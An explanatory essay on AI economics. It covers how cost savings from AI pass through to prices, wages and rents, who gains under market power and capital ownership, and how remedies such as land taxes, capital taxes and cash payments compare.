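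The effect on workers therefore depends on which input runs short. A shortage of chips protects them because it limits machines but not people, while a shortage of energy or land hurts them because machine owners can outbid them for it. In Noahpinion, Noah Smith is fairly optimistic because chip factories have been getting more expensive much faster than energy, which suggests chips will be the tighter limit. If energy or land is the tighter limit instead, he supports restricting how much of both data centres can use. Markets have sometimes let distant buyers take resources that local people needed to survive. In late nineteenth-century India, for example, growing crops for sale may have worsened a famine that killed millions.

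When land is scarce, automation makes its owners richer, whereas cheap American grain ruined landowners in eastern England. Restrepo shows that even if land and energy are limited, the total income from wages, land and energy still rises, not counting income from computing. A family that owned its home and some farmland could gain more in rent than it lost in pay, but a family that rented its home would earn less and pay more rent.

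## What stops price cuts from reaching buyers: market power, land and ownership of machines

The company that supplies the AI and the firm that uses it can keep savings from automation, as landowners can. Each decides how much of the saving to pass on before a household sees a lower price. The household may then spend some of what it does receive on higher rent, and people with no income can't buy even cheap goods.

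### From the AI company to the household

Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price. It is close to 100% where many sellers compete. A seller with no rivals usually cuts its price too, because a lower price attracts more buyers, but often by less than the fall in cost.

Suppose a firm needs one unit of AI for each product it sells and has no other costs. Nobody buys the product at $100, and sales rise steadily as the price comes down. Every seller decides how much to sell after allowing for its rivals' sales. The table shows what households pay when the computing behind each unit of AI falls in cost from $40 to $20:

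| AI companies | Firms selling to households | Price before | Price after | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | $40 | $20 | 100% |
| Ten | Ten | $50 | $34 | 83% |
| One | Many | $70 | $60 | 50% |
| Two | Two | $73 | $64 | 44% |
| One | One | $85 | $80 | 25% |

These shares depend on how buyers respond to the price. High markups don't always mean low pass-through. A monopolist that always charged 50% more than cost would cut its price by $30 if its cost fell by $20.

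Firms increasingly let software set their prices, which could also affect how much of a cost saving reaches buyers. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) describes a simulation in which two competing sellers used algorithms that learned what to charge. When their costs fell, one passed on 56% of the saving and the other 44%. The paper does not present this as evidence of collusion, and the simulation covered only one size of cost cut.

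Firms that use AI pricing software have slightly higher markups. In *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (2026), Adams, Liu and Miller identified these firms from American job advertisements. When the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs rose by 1 percentage point, its markup grew by about 0.3% and its workforce by nearly 3%. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt the software, so it may not have caused all of this growth. Even if it did, a 0.3% rise in markups is tiny compared with the cost savings that AI companies promise.

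### What inventors kept in the past

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises his method, which was to look for profits above the normal return on investment and risk in all private business except farming. His estimate depends on how fast innovation raises productivity, how much of the gain innovators capture in the first year, and how quickly competitors erode their share.

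Nordhaus put the inventor's share of an invention's value at 7% in the first year and assumed that share shrinks by 20% a year. If an invention is worth $100 a year to society, the inventor gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth. The rest goes mainly to buyers through lower prices, and they keep benefiting after the inventor's extra profit has disappeared. With future gains discounted at about 9% a year, the inventor gets roughly 2.2% of the total.

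Nordhaus calculated that if technology companies had captured 90% of the gains from faster innovation after 1995, their value could have risen by $6 trillion, close to the actual rise by 2000. At the estimated historical share, it could have risen by only $400 billion. He suggested that investors in the dot-com boom had overestimated how much of the gains these companies could keep.

AI companies might keep more of the gain than earlier inventors did. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that training a leading model is so expensive that only a handful of companies can compete. The company with the best model can run copies on all the computers it can get, so it may take most of the market. But so far competitors have copied advances quickly, and the price of AI of a given quality has fallen sharply. Even if AI companies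 kept ten times the share that earlier inventors kept, 78% of the gain would go to others.

The evidence on firms that use AI is also mixed. The OECD paper *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds no significant link between using older, non-generative AI and greater market power, but finds that sales are more concentrated where AI innovation is more concentrated. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, predict from a model that wider use of AI will probably make industries less concentrated, while markups could rise or fall.

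Nordhaus's estimate is good evidence that inventors do not normally keep most of the gain. It is weaker evidence that workers will benefit much from AI, because it leaves out the normal return on capital. If data centres and robots do most of the work, their owners could receive most of the country's income even if they earned no monopoly profit.

### How cheap AI can hurt workers, and expensive AI can hurt them again

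*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) studies a country that buys AI from a foreign monopolist. Firms in one sector can use AI to replace all their unskilled workers. The displaced workers crowd into the other sector, where their pay falls because each extra worker adds less output.

Making a machine more expensive usually helps the workers it replaced, because firms start hiring people again. In this model, firms either adopt AI completely or don't use it, so a moderate price rise makes the automated goods more expensive without bringing back any jobs. Displaced workers can therefore lose when AI arrives and lose again when its supplier raises the price, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm".

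A simplified version with invented numbers shows the two losses. Before AI, each automated product takes an hour of unskilled work at $10. After firms adopt AI, unskilled pay falls to $7 an hour. Households spend a quarter of their money on automated goods, and other prices stay the same.

| AI fee per product | Real wage of displaced workers | Real wage of workers whose pay has not changed |
|---|---|---|
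| $1 | +24% | +78% |
| $3 | −5% | +35% |
| $7 | −23% | +9% |

When the supplier charges $3 for AI, the displaced workers are slightly worse off. If it then raises the fee to $7, the displaced workers lose much more, and other workers lose most of their gain. The displaced workers break even at a fee of about $2.40, and at $1 even they are better off.

The supplier can't charge more than $7, because a firm could then save money by hiring someone at the new, lower wage. Lower wages therefore limit the price of AI, although this does little to help the people whose pay has fallen.

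The supplier can also charge each firm a fixed access fee, which drives some firms out of business and leaves buyers with less choice. If the government capped the fee per product at about $5.90, the supplier could add an access fee equal to each firm's other fixed costs. Half the firms would then close if incomes stayed the same. If the price elasticity of demand for each firm's product were 5, the loss of choice would cancel the benefit of the lower fee per product. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that regulators need to control both fees.

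Both fees also take money out of the country. Athey and Scott Morton suggest the model may also fit a country with its own AI companies if few people there share in the profits.

Double harm is also possible when firms adjust gradually. In a simpler model by Athey and Scott Morton, it can happen if AI gets so cheap that it replaces skilled workers too. The sector that uses AI then relies more on unskilled workers than the other sector does, so a higher AI price shrinks that sector and lowers unskilled workers' pay. Gradual adoption does less harm in Jackson and Kanik's model, where a monopolist's high price slows the replacement of workers and protects some of their pay. Even there, competition produces enough extra output that suitable taxes and transfers could leave every group of workers better off. Real firms probably fall between gradual and all-or-nothing adoption. A closed call centre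 is hard to reopen, but a firm that uses AI for half its translations can easily send more of them to people.

The steep fall in AI prices suggests that no supplier yet has the power this model assumes. But the first kind of harm can occur without a monopoly, and cheaper AI would make up for it only if prices fell far enough.

### Why rents can rise when other things get cheap

When goods get cheaper, households have money left over. They can buy more of the same goods, but eventually they want something else. If they want homes in a town where nobody can build more, they bid up the rent.

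Suppose every household in such a town earns $1,000 a week and spends $600 on goods and $400 on rent. Goods then become 80% cheaper. Each household buys twice as many, which costs $240, and bids the remaining $760 for housing. Rents rise by 90%, but the town has no more homes than before. The goods each household used to buy now cost $480 less, and $360 of that saving goes to landlords.

A tenant whose pay hasn't changed still gains, because they can keep the same home and buy twice as many goods. A tenant whose pay has fallen to $600 cannot afford the rent even if they buy nothing else. A displaced worker who owns a home avoids the higher rent and could sell the home for more.

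How much rents rise depends on what people want. If households had bought five times as many goods, they would still have spent $600 on them, and rents would not have changed. Rents are more likely to rise sharply when people already have most of the goods they want, as Americans eventually did with cotton cloth.

RethinkX's *Why will all products and services get cheaper not just some* argues that AI and humanoid robots will also lower the price of services that earlier machines barely affected, such as health care, childcare and construction. That is plausible for the part of the price that pays for labour. Robots might build a house very cheaply, but they can't make more land in central London. Cheaper construction would help most where planning rules allow taller buildings or new suburbs.

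Some goods, such as seaside villas, original paintings and front-row seats, are valuable because few people can have them. If everyone's income doubles, the number of front-row seats stays the same, so their price rises until all but the highest bidders give up.

Local services are less certain to become expensive. Athey and Scott Morton point out that displaced workers may move into these services, which lowers pay and can hold down prices. Services such as haircuts could therefore be cheap even in a city where flats are expensive.

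### Rich and poor households face different price rises

Even when average prices fall, households may not benefit equally. Jaravel (2018), in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, used barcode data to compare what American households paid in shops between 2004 and 2015. Prices rose 0.66 percentage points a year faster for the poorest fifth than for the richest fifth. When Jaravel included the benefit of new products, the gap widened to 0.88 points.

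The barcode data cover only about 15% of household spending, according to Equitable Growth's *Product innovations and inflation in the U.S. retail sector have magnified inequality*. For all spending, Jaravel found an inflation gap between rich and poor households of 0.37 percentage points a year. Over eleven years, prices end up about 4% higher for the poorest fifth. The wider measure is less precise because it applies the same price rise to rich and poor households within each category of goods.

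As incomes at the top rose, wealthy households spent more and firms brought out more products for them. Competition between these products lowered markups. Organic spinach cost 60% more than ordinary spinach in 2004 but only 7% more in 2015. Jaravel estimated that when demand for a group of products grew 1 percentage point faster, inflation for existing products in that group was 0.42 points lower. This effect accounted for more than half of the inflation gap between rich and poor households.

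Rising demand makes land more expensive rather than cheaper, because competitors can't produce more of it. If AI makes the rich much richer, the goods they buy could improve and fall in price faster than other goods, while their spending on property makes housing more expensive for everyone.

When costs go up, poorer households often suffer most because they buy cheaper brands. NBER's *When Input Prices Rise, Cheaper Varieties See Higher Inflation* reports that sellers pass on changes in the cost of coffee beans cent for cent. When bean prices rose 10%, the cheapest coffees went up about 5.7% and the most expensive only 1.8%. *Measuring cost of living inequality during an inflation surge* (2026), published by Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies, found a similar pattern between 2021 and 2023.

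The same arithmetic could favour poorer households when costs fall. If AI saved 50 cents on every packet and sellers passed on the full saving, a $4 coffee would become 12.5% cheaper and a $12 coffee about 4% cheaper. Whether sellers pass on savings as fully as cost increases depends on competition between the cheap brands.

### Would cheap goods make everyone rich?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a well-known case for abundance in his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He asked readers to imagine that everything, including housing, "became half as expensive every two years". In May 2024, Elon Musk told a technology conference in Paris that, if AI went well, probably nobody would have a job and there would be a "universal high income".

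If prices halved every two years, they would be about 97% lower after ten years. Someone whose pay had fallen by 90% could then buy about three times as much as before. Most people could therefore be much better off even if pay collapsed along with prices, provided that housing also became cheap and they still had some pay.

*Demand supply and AI* gives the common reply that people without pay cannot buy the goods, and adds that "Robots do not buy cars". This is true for a person with no other income, since somebody with no money cannot buy even a one-cent loaf. The reply is weaker for the economy as a whole, because the money from sales goes to people who can spend or invest it.

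In the same essay, Altman also proposed a yearly tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies and privately owned land, with the proceeds going to every adult. Musk's phrase likewise implies that people would receive an income as well as lower prices.

People who live on benefits may gain little from cheaper goods if their payments are tied to prices. When prices rise more slowly, so do the payments, and their buying power stays the same while the rest of the country gets richer. Jaravel describes a small example in which cheaper organic food slowed the official rise in food prices, and therefore in American food stamps, although most recipients did not buy organic food.

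Whether most people get rich therefore depends largely on who owns the machines. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). Growiec and colleagues cite American figures of 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies.

Suppose ten people earn the same pay, and one of them owns 80% of the capital while the other nine share the rest equally. If output is 100 and labour's share is 60%, each of the nine receives 6.9, of which 6 is pay. If labour's share falls to 10%, each receives only 3.0 from the same output. Output would have to rise to about 2.3 times its original level for the nine to receive as much as before. For someone who owned no capital, it would have to rise to six times that level.

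### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy covers all these losses:

| Remedy | Loss it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Competition policy | Savings that sellers keep as wider markups | Does not replace lost pay or lower rents |
| Tax on AI profits | The same, by sharing out the profit | Profits may be small when workers first lose pay |
| Tax on land | Savings that landowners collect as rent | Helps tenants only if the government shares the money |
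| Tax on capital | Income that moves from workers to owners | May discourage investment and so lower wages |
| Shares in ownership | The same, by giving more people part of the return | People may sell their shares, or the shares may lose value |
| Cash payments | Lost pay, whatever the cause | Need a lasting source of money, and can push up rents |

Competition policy does the most for buyers, but *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) warns that rules designed to lower prices can also give AI companies less reason to improve their models. Athey and Scott Morton share this concern about innovation. Nordhaus estimates that past inventors received a very small share of the gains, yet they kept innovating. If his estimate applies to AI, the trade-off between lower prices and innovation matters less.

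Some AI companies have said they expect to pay more tax. Jackson and Kanik quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in 2025 that the answer would involve "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies". They also cite a 2026 OpenAI proposal for higher taxes on capital gains, company profits and the returns from AI.

At first, a tax on AI profits alone may not raise enough to compensate displaced workers. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation of a monopoly, the profits cannot cover their losses until AI is about six times as productive as it was when firms first adopted it. Before then, the government would also have to tax workers whose pay has risen because of AI, such as the engineers who build it.

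Growiec and colleagues expect the most lasting results from giving everybody capital, or from a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income. In their model, nearly all income eventually comes from computers and robots, so a tax on anything else would raise less and less revenue. The link to capital income matters because a payment that only kept up with prices would protect people from poverty but give them no share of the growth.

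Their model doesn't include land, so it cannot show whether a land tax would do better. In the town with the fixed number of homes, a land tax could recover the landlords' extra $360 without reducing the amount of land. Giving the tenants cash from another source would let them bid more for the same homes, and some of that money would also go to the landlords.

Taxing the use of AI is harder to judge. *Price of Intelligence* argues against such taxes because AI companies with market power already charge too much, and a tax could raise prices further. It finds that these companies would do the most good by charging close to cost, except perhaps in the very short run, when a higher price would slow the disruption to jobs.

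In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a tax could instead fall on a monopoly AI supplier. If the supplier already charges $7 and the government adds a tax of $1 per product, firms will drop AI unless the supplier cuts its fee to $6. If AI companies compete and already charge close to cost, they cannot absorb the tax, so buyers pay it.

This matters most to countries that import AI, since they may find it hard to tax foreign companies' profits or give their citizens shares in those companies. Growiec and colleagues note that inequality among the people of such a country is the same whether the income goes to foreign owners or to an AI that controls its own money.
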